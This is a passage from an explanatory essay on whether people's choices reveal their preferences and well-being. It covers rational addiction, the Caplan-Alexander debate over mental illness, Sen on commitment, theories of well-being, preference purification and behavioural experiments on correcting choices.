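
Someone's bias can even help an observer who knows about it infer their preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so their path does not show which one they value more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer.

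It is less clear how accurate the assumptions have to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations in which small errors about how people choose led to only small errors about their goals, provided certain conditions were likely to hold. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even very mild errors about how people choose can lead to very large errors about their goals. The two findings are compatible, but an observer who cannot check the conditions should not be confident.

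Weak assumptions also let an observer infer little about someone's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that this person does nearly as well as possible in the long run, the observer can work out the person's favourite act in each situation, but nothing general about how they rank the other acts.

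### The rational addict

Addiction is a hard case because both explanations are plausible. Addicts may fail to do what they want, or they may want the drug more than what they lose by taking it.

In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory in which addicts plan well. In their model, using a drug now makes a person want it more later and can make their later life worse. Rational addicts foresee both effects and choose the pattern of use that gives them the most utility over their lives. The theory predicts that smokers who expect cigarettes to become more expensive next year will cut down now, because smoking now would strengthen a habit that will soon cost more. But such a response would show only that smokers look ahead, since a smoker who looks ahead and wishes he could stop has the same reason to cut down.

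There is good evidence that many addicts are skilled at getting drugs. Gershman cites research on people who tamper with medical records or go from doctor to doctor until one gives them a prescription. In a 1985 study, daily heroin users used about $36 worth of the drug a day and paid for it through organised economic activity, often in the heroin trade itself. So addiction need not damage people's ability to take the means to their ends. Gershman suggests it affects which goals they choose. This leaves open whether, all things considered, they want to get the drug.

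### Would they stop at gunpoint?

In *The Economics of Szasz*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) applies a similar idea to mental illness, building on the work of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Economists explain what people do by their *preferences* (what they want) and their *constraints* (what they are able to do). Caplan argues that physical illness mainly changes constraints, whereas most mental disorders are unusual preferences. In his view, an alcoholic has a very strong preference for alcohol over other goods, and someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) has a strong dislike of work and a taste for variety.

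Caplan's test is whether incentives alone would change the behaviour. A gun to the head will not make a paralysed man walk, but it would make most alcoholics stop drinking, so they must have been able to stop all along. Weaker, real incentives also change behaviour. Caplan cites evidence that people buy fewer hard drugs when prices rise, and that many heavy users will quit completely for a moderate payment.

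This is good evidence that addicts can stop, but much weaker evidence that their drinking or drug use serves their goals. The man in the smoky bar would also put out his cigarette at gunpoint, because the threat gives him a strong new reason to. That doesn't show that he wanted to smoke more than he wanted to quit. A weak-willed person and a person with unusual goals can respond to the threat in the same way.

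The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has argued with Caplan about this since *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015). He compares a woman with ADHD and depression to an executive with flu. Both would like to work hard, but both go home early and lie in bed. Caplan, in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, answers that flu changes both preferences and constraints, since he can't lift as much weight when he is ill. Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, replies that being able to lift less is not what people mind about flu. He adds that when he had shingles, he scratched constantly but would have stopped at gunpoint, so by Caplan's test shingles would just be a new preference for scratching.

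Alexander distinguishes *goals*, which are desires that people endorse, from *urges*, which they would rather not have. He assumes that people act on whichever is stronger, and illustrates this with an alcoholic whose goal of staying sober for his family has a strength of 100 and whose urge to drink has a strength of 200. The man then gets help:

| Change | Staying sober | Drinking |
|---|---|---|
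| At the start | 100 | 200 |
| Takes a drug that reduces the craving | 100 | 180 |
| Joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 |
| Thinks vividly about his family in therapy | 130 | 180 |
| His boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 |
| Hands over $20,000 that he gets back only if he stays sober for a year | 170 | 180 |
| Reads a book about making choices over time | 190 | 180 |

He stays sober only after the last step. A few months later a friend dies, which makes drinking more attractive, and he stops going to meetings. The balance is now 170 to 200, and he drinks again. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how someone can respond to every incentive and still often act against his goals.

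Alexander's distinction fits this man better than Sinhababu's. If the man's craving never fades, it has great lasting strength, so Sinhababu's standard may imply that he is rational to drink. Alexander can say that the man is failing by his own standards, because he doesn't endorse the craving. But a Humean who says this has to explain why endorsed desires should count for more than stronger ones, which is close to Korsgaard's original complaint.

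Sripada thinks the test misleads because a threat that works for five minutes shows little about what someone can keep up for years. People with obsessive compulsive disorder can resist any one urge to wash their hands, but they may have hundreds of urges a day, and resisting them all is exhausting. People with ADHD resist most distractions, but the few that get through are enough to ruin a long piece of work.

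In a later reply, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander objects that no behaviour could refute Caplan's theory. If a psychotic man keeps attacking the police after they threaten to shoot, Caplan could say that the man prefers to attack them and die. However, Caplan's own rule is that a constraint is likely when a threat fails, so he could accept that this man is constrained and still hold that most alcoholics are not.

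### Regret, treatment and self-binding

If incentives cannot distinguish an urge from a goal, perhaps people's attitudes to their own behaviour can. Caplan is suspicious when alcoholics say they regret drinking, because expressing regret is a good way to avoid blame. Alexander describes a man who goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, gets drunk after one very bad day, and is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself. It is hard to believe that this man is only pretending to regret his drinking. Alexander also estimates that about 95 per cent of psychiatric outpatients are there by choice.

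Caplan replies that people can feel real remorse, or wish they had different preferences, without being ill. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether they are doing what they most want. Sripada presents a dilemma about a depressed woman who stays in bed but keeps going to a clinic for help. If staying in bed is her strongest preference, it is unclear why she works so hard to get rid of that preference. If her desire to get rid of it is stronger, then staying in bed is not what she most wants. Caplan could say that each preference is strongest at a different time, but then no single act shows what she wants overall.

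*Self-binding*, or restricting one's own future choices, is often better evidence than regret because it requires a sacrifice. The alcoholic who hands over $20,000 is doing more than saying what people want to hear. Caplan argues that if many people were really divided against themselves, stickK, a company that helps people make binding commitments, would be a tech giant. But people may fail to foresee temptation, or may make it harder to drink without stickK, such as by avoiding bars or joining Alcoholics Anonymous.

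Self-binding shows what someone wanted when they made the commitment, but not that this desire should take priority. Alexander admits that a person of normal weight may want to be as thin as a supermodel and regard ordinary hunger as an unwelcome urge. If endorsed goals always take priority, this person fails by their own standard whenever they eat a normal meal. He raises a similar problem about gay people in strict religious communities who would rather be straight.

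Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to words and deposits, because they are behaviour too. A perverse enough planner could lead someone to regret what he values and bind himself to what he hates. Regret and self-binding are informative only if we make the sensible assumptions that people usually mean what they say and try to protect what they care about.

With their help, an observer can at least distinguish two versions of Howard. If he booked the injections himself, paid a deposit he would lose by cancelling, and panicked when he saw the needle, he probably failed to do what he wanted. If he has calmly turned down the injections every year for a decade and has never regretted it, a Humean should take seriously the possibility that he would rather die at fifty.

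## Are people's choices best for them?

Suppose Howard really would rather die at fifty than have the injections. Refusing them then serves his aims, but it may still be bad for him. An observer can reach three different verdicts on a choice:

- It serves the person's aims, given what they believe.
- It serves the aims they would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly.
- It is good for them, because it makes their own life go better.

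When Williams's drinker mistakes petrol for gin and drinks it, his choice makes sense given his aims and beliefs, but he wouldn't make it if he knew the facts, and it is bad for him. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger may serve her aims, and might have the same aims if she knew everything, yet she may be worse off for it. A child whose father makes him take medicine gets something that is good for him but that he doesn't want. Relative rationality concerns only whether a choice makes sense given the person's aims and beliefs, so showing that people's choices are good for them takes a further argument.

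### Choosing what is worse for oneself

Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that economists had failed to distinguish these verdicts. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that his argument relies on a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. People act from *sympathy* when someone else's suffering makes them suffer too, so that helping also relieves their own distress. They act from *commitment* when they choose something they believe will leave them worse off than another available option. In Sen's example, your concern about torture is sympathy if hearing about it makes you feel sick, and commitment if it doesn't make you feel any worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

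Suppose the kidney donor knows the risks, dreads the operation and doesn't expect to feel proud afterwards. She donates because she thinks the stranger's life matters more than her comfort. By the relative standard she is rational, since donating is the best way to achieve what she most wants. If her choice alone proves that she expects to be better off, then "better off" just means "getting what she chose". Self-sacrifice would then be impossible by definition, and we would learn nothing about how her life is going from the claim that she is better off.

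Sen complained that economists give each person a single ranking of outcomes and use it to represent the person's interests, welfare, choices and opinions about what should be done. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says that anyone with no use for the distinctions between them "must be a bit of a fool".

Commitment is often hard to tell from a subtler kind of self-interest. Perhaps the donor wants to avoid feeling guilty. We could ask whether she would still donate if she could take a pill that removed the guilt. If she would, she isn't donating to relieve guilt. Many choices also have mixed motives. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's remark that a choice may be a compromise in which personal welfare is only one consideration.

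*Cost-benefit analysis* often measures how much a policy benefits people by what they would pay for it. But if a man would pay £20 to protect a forest he will never visit, the £20 may measure his principles rather than any benefit to him. Hausman and McPherson (2009) add in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

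### Is getting what you want good for you?

Philosophers use *well-being* to mean what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* divides theories of it into three kinds. Hedonists think well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it consists of getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

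On the simplest desire theory, your life goes better whenever something you want comes about, even if you never find out. The theory explains why an evening of dancing is good for Ronnie and bad for Bradley. It also appeals to people who don't want experts to decide what is good for others.

In Parfit's best-known objection to the simplest desire theory, you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. You feel sorry for her and strongly want her to recover. You never see her again, and she recovers long after you have forgotten her. The theory implies that her recovery makes *your* life better, which is hard to believe.

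A desire theorist can reply that only desires about one's own life count, but it is hard to say which desires those are. Suppose a woman spends thirty years campaigning for research into the same disease, and scientists find a cure after she has retired and lost touch. Many people would say her life went better because her work succeeded. She and the traveller both wanted people to recover, so the difference must lie in the part this desire played in their lives. A stricter theorist could count only successes the person learns about, but then the cure doesn't make the campaigner's life better unless somebody tells her about it.

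Another reply distinguishes a broad sense of "want", in which people want whatever they are disposed to pursue, from a narrow sense, in which they want only what attracts or excites them. The donor wants to donate in the broad sense but perhaps not in the narrow one, so on a theory that uses the narrow sense, she may have sacrificed her own good. This distinction doesn't help with the stranger on the train, because you may have wanted the stranger's recovery in the narrow sense too.

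Parfit also imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes the user wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose. The user has a lifetime's supply and can satisfy the desire at once. If well-being is the total of satisfied desires, getting addicted would make most people's lives better. Desire theorists can avoid this conclusion by giving priority to people's preferences about their lives as a whole, since hardly anyone would prefer a life with the addiction. On this view, a life with fewer satisfied desires can be better for someone.

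### Would better information help?

Many desire theorists count only *informed desires*, which are the desires a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. This rules out the man's desire to drink from the bottle of petrol, but not the donor's desire to give, because she already knows the facts. Information can correct people's mistakes about what will happen without making them care more about their own good.

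Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information also creates a problem. Suppose a farmer wonders whether to leave his village. To be fully informed, he would have to know what it is like to be a concert pianist, a soldier, a monk and much else. Someone who knew all this might care for none of the things the farmer loves, and might find his life dull. It is unclear why this person's tastes should determine what is good for the farmer.

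Railton answers by asking what the informed self would want for the actual self as he is now, an approach Sobel adapted for his theory of reasons. The informed self, acting as an adviser, might find the village fair boring and still recommend it to the farmer. This helps, but the adviser must also care about the farmer, and someone so different might pity or despise him. If we stipulate that the adviser wants what is good for the farmer, we must already know what that is.

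A more modest approach is to correct only the mistakes that affect the decision. The farmer may need to know what a city flat would cost and how lonely newcomers tend to be, but not what it is like to be a monk. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) makes a similar point about economists who want only to help people find better means to their own ends. These economists can avoid much of the dispute about ideal selves, but only if they can find out what those ends are.

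### Wanting less because one has less

Desires can also adapt to bad circumstances, as Sen suggested about the Indian women who expected little health care. Jon Elster compared such *adaptive preferences* to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If well-being is getting what one wants, a woman who has learned to want very little may be doing well, and a government could improve her life by persuading her to want even less.

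The informed-desire theory gives the right answer if she would want more after learning how other women live, but she might remain content. A theorist could then discount desires that people formed because they had few options. Yet adaptation is often healthy. A dancer who loses the use of her legs and comes to love composing has also adjusted her desires to what is possible, and it would be insulting to say her new life is good only by a corrupted standard.

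Perhaps the dancer's case differs from the poor woman's because composing is worth loving and going without medicine is not worth accepting. This explanation appeals to an objective list, but it may be simpler than saying that the dancer chose her new aims freely while other people's power shaped the woman's. Free choice can't be all that matters, because many good desires come from pressures that nobody chose, such as a strict upbringing. A desire theorist can hold that the woman's present wishes determine what is good for her now, and still say that her circumstances are unjust and that she would have had more of what she wanted if she had grown up with more options. This is consistent, but it provides no grounds for criticizing how her life is going today.

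Objective list theorists have to defend their lists against people who sincerely reject them. Rawls imagined a brilliant man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks, and accepted that a life spent counting them would be good for him if he really had no other interests. An objective list theorist would probably disagree, but should hesitate to conclude that forcing the man to stop would make him better off.

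Objective goods also differ from absolute reasons. Someone who thinks that reasons depend on desires could believe that friendship would be good for a hermit who doesn't want it, but that he has no reason to seek it. And if there are absolute reasons, some may be reasons for people to do what is worse for them. Perhaps Ronnie ought to save the drowning stranger even if he will catch pneumonia by doing so.

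### Choices as evidence

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) argues that well-being does not consist in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. One reason is that he defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant. If a woman donates to help a stranger, her ranking includes the stranger's needs, so it cannot also be a ranking of what is good for her.

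Hausman nevertheless defends economists who rely on preferences. He argues in *Preferences in Welfare Economics* (2012) that preferences are *evidence* of well-being, whichever theory of well-being is true, because people usually care about their own lives and know a good deal about them. If a commuter chooses the train over the bus every day, the train is probably better for her, whether that means more pleasant, closer to what she wants, or better for her health.

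According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), Hausman thinks people's preferences are good evidence of what is best for them when those preferences are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. The sources of distortion he lists include overconfidence, inattention, addiction and a bias towards leaving things as they are. The donor's preference is not self-interested, and the petrol drinker's is not well informed.

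Some mistakes are easy to recognise. Infante and his co-authors mention energy companies that sell the same electricity under different price plans. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest supplier, and it is safe to assume they would rather pay less for the same thing. Their other examples are harder to judge. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for those sums. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who chose and $7.12 for those who already had it. The way the experimenters put the question hardly seems a good reason to value a mug twice as much, but nothing in the results shows which figure is wrong.

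Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of well-being. We trust a barometer because we can check it against the weather outside. To check preferences in the same way, we need some other sign of how well people are doing, and how we choose that sign may depend on a theory of well-being.

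One possible check is to compare people's choices with what they think would make them happier. In a 2012 study, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones gave people hypothetical choices and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6 hours. Across the scenarios, people chose the option they thought would make them happier about 83 per cent of the time. The exceptions followed patterns, and expected effects on people's sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and families' happiness helped explain their choices beyond their own expected happiness.

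A hedonist would say that in these exceptions, people would knowingly choose what is worse for them. A desire theorist can say that people want a sense of purpose as well as happiness, and an objective list theorist can say that purpose is good for them anyway. The study therefore shows that choices and expected happiness usually agree, but it can't show which is the better guide to what is good for people when they differ. People can also be wrong about what will make them happy, and the study measured only their predictions.

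### "As judged by themselves"

Governments and companies have to decide how to present options even when they don't want to tell people what to choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein give the example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is at the front of the counter. The manager has to put something there, and she can't stay neutral by giving customers "what they want" if their choices depend on the display. Thaler and Sunstein recommend *nudges*, such as putting the fruit in front, which steer people towards better choices without removing any options.

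Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, so the test is not whether people approve of what they actually chose. Hausman calls this general approach *preference purification*, and it puts an informed-desire theory into practice. An economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and uses the corrected preferences to measure welfare.

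Infante and his co-authors also describe a more cautious method, proposed by B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, that doesn't assume people have true preferences hidden behind their choices. The analyst separates the options from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how good the options are for the person. The analyst ranks one option above another if the person picks it under all such conditions, and leaves the two unranked if the choice changes with the conditions. The analyst can also discard choices people made when something impaired their ability to take in information or carry out their plans.

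Suppose a woman values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. She would take the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug however the experimenters put the question, so the analyst can rank those pairs, but cannot rank the mug against any sum between $3.12 and $7.12. If there were good evidence that people misunderstand the question when selling, the analyst could discard those answers and be left with a single value of $3.12.

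This is an honest way to deal with conflicting choices, but it may leave the cafeteria manager without advice, since the customers' choices between cake and fruit depend on the display. It also requires the analyst to decide which features of a situation are irrelevant. Maurice, for example, cares whether staying at home means having turned down the mountains, though an analyst might treat that as an ancillary condition.

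### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that preference purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell. On this picture, hunger, inattention and habit belong to the shell, and the person's real preferences belong to the agent. But nobody has explained how the agent reasons or why its preferences would be complete and consistent, and consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

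"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" uses an imaginary man called SuperReasoner to test whether correcting people's mistakes would reveal what they prefer. He is exactly like Joe, an ordinary customer at a cafeteria, except that he has perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed in front. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever he feels like, and that may depend on the display. In that case, correcting all of Joe's mistakes wouldn't reveal a preference between cake and fruit.

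The argument shows that removing errors won't necessarily leave a complete set of preferences. It leaves open whether SuperReasoner's choices depend on the display, and it is weak for choices such as the one between electricity suppliers.

Defenders of purification do not have to assume an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2023) argues that purification can rely on structural rationality rather than on any particular process of reasoning. Hausman replies that purified preferences are an account of what matters most to a real person, who can accept or dispute that account (quoted in Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball 2020, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*).

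Thoma agrees that purified preferences need not already exist inside anyone. They could be the preferences a person ought to have, given everything they care about. But she argues that the project still fails when what people care about is vague. Suppose a woman looking for a flat cares about space, a short commute and being near nature. She prefers a medium-sized flat with a short commute to a small one near nature. She also prefers a large flat with a long commute to the medium-sized one, and the small one to the large one, because the flat she prefers in each pair is better in two of the three respects. Her preferences form a cycle. Decision theory requires her to revise at least one of them but doesn't determine which, and her own concerns may not settle this either.

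Thoma calls it a *precision fallacy* to infer that, because the woman ought to have precise preferences, there is a precise fact about what is best for her. There may be no such fact until she decides how much a shorter commute is worth to her. Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids the fallacy because it can leave some options unranked. An economist could also avoid it by adopting an objective standard of welfare, but would then no longer defer to the woman's judgement.

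### What people do when they reconsider

If purification is possible, people who think again should become more consistent and settle on the same preferences each time. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball tested both predictions with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. The researchers presented the same decision in different ways, for example as a 50 per cent chance of a further 50 per cent chance of a prize, and elsewhere as a 25 per cent chance of the same prize. They then showed students pairs of answers that conflicted and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Of the students they invited back, 237 repeated the whole process two to four weeks later.

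These 237 students began with 22.4 per cent of the possible inconsistencies and ended the second session with 8.4 per cent. They revised 46 per cent of conflicting pairs but only 1.9 per cent of pairs that already agreed, so they weren't changing answers just because someone asked. But the researchers had pointed out the conflict, which may have suggested that it needed fixing.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had given up a safe investment at 35 to reach that choice. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9 per cent at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Like Maurice, these students may have cared about what they had turned down, although giving up the safe investment made some more cautious and others less cautious.

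The results on whether students settled on the same preferences are more mixed. Among students who saw the same sums of money in both sessions, 72.5 per cent of first answers and 77.7 per cent of reconsidered answers matched across the sessions. Reconsidering made students' preferences slightly more stable, but more than a fifth of their reconsidered answers still changed within a month.

Students who revised an answer also gave their reasons. In 45.7 per cent of cases they said they had made a mistake, and in 38.4 per cent they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret both reasons as endorsement of the axiom that the two choices should be the same. They think the second reason also suggests that deliberating helped students understand their preferences better. But that reason fits Thoma's view at least as well, since these students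 may have been making their preferences precise for the first time.

An experiment in Bonn by Herweg and colleagues bears on whether people would want a consistent adviser to decide for them. It offered subjects "choice assistants" that would apply the axioms for them. Of the 237 subjects in the main group, about 11 per cent never broke any of the four axioms. Another 11 per cent broke at least one, but accepted every axiom they had broken and corrected their choices. About 23 per cent broke at least one and knowingly stood by every violation. The remaining subjects, more than half, didn't fit any of these descriptions. A planner who "corrected" everyone's choices would help some people by their own standards but overrule a larger group, and for most people the planner couldn't tell whether they were being helped or overruled.

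### Can anyone detect a choice that could be better?

A policy that corrects people's mistakes needs a way to identify those mistakes. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice *improvable* if a perfect adviser with the same information and objectives as the person would have chosen differently. They compared three ways of detecting improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

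In a typical task, people chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. The sure sum was always $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payoff. With an even chance of $30, for example, it was $16 or $14. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the sure sum half the time. Most people took it much more often, and the researchers asked whether this caution was a mistake.

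| Test | Result | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Can people state the chances and prizes correctly? | They took the sure sum in 75% of tasks they described correctly and 67% of tasks they described wrongly | Caution is not a mistake |
| Are they confident in their choice? | They took the sure sum in 78% of choices when their confidence was at least 50 out of 100, and in 43% when it was lower | Too *little* caution is a mistake |
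| Do they choose in the same way when there is no risk? | They took the sure sum in 76% of the gambles, and the matching option in 64% of similar tasks without risk | Caution is a mistake |

In the tasks without risk, both options paid a guaranteed amount, but people had to do arithmetic to work out at least one of the amounts. Anyone who chose the smaller amount clearly made an error. If people show the same pattern of choices in these tasks as in gambles, the same kind of error might explain both.

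The three tests give conflicting results, and further experiments revealed faults in each. The test of understanding missed about a quarter of the clear errors in the tasks without risk. People could describe both options correctly and still pick the smaller payment, perhaps because they didn't trust their arithmetic.

To examine the test of confidence, the researchers asked 600 more people why they had felt less than fully confident. For half of the choices between gambles, the top reason was that their chosen option was risky. A top reason implied that they might have decided badly, for example by using a mental shortcut, in only 22 per cent of cases. People can therefore report less than full confidence because they might lose, even when they are quite sure that the gamble was worth taking.

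The third test failed mainly because many people mistook the tasks without risk for gambles. When they understood that there was no risk, their choices in those tasks mostly stopped resembling their choices about gambles, but they remained cautious about real gambles. On this evidence, much of people's caution about small bets may be a genuine preference, although the test of understanding probably misses some errors about bets too.

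Bernheim and colleagues also describe a limit to any such test. They consider the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they care too little about their health. Evidence might show that drinkers have false beliefs about the risks or never think about them. But if someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the researchers can't see what evidence would prove that person wrong. An objective list theorist could reply that the disagreement is about value, so we shouldn't expect an experiment to settle it. Even so, a government that overrules informed drinkers can no longer say it is making them better off by their own judgment.

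People who control other people's choices may not apply that standard. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2025) let members of the American public limit how many boxes another person could open in a risky game. Each of the 25 boxes was worth $20, but one unknown box would wipe out all the winnings. Some players had to decide on the spot, some had a day to think, and some could revise their first decision the next day.

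On average, respondents set the same cap whether or not players had time to think. If they wanted to protect players only from hasty decisions, they should have relaxed the cap for players who had time. They tended to allow more boxes than they thought best, so they weren't simply imposing their own view. Grossmann suggests that they used the cap to restrain the most reckless players, whom a day's thought might not change. Respondents also expected that, with time to think, the average player would take less risk and so come closer to what respondents thought best.
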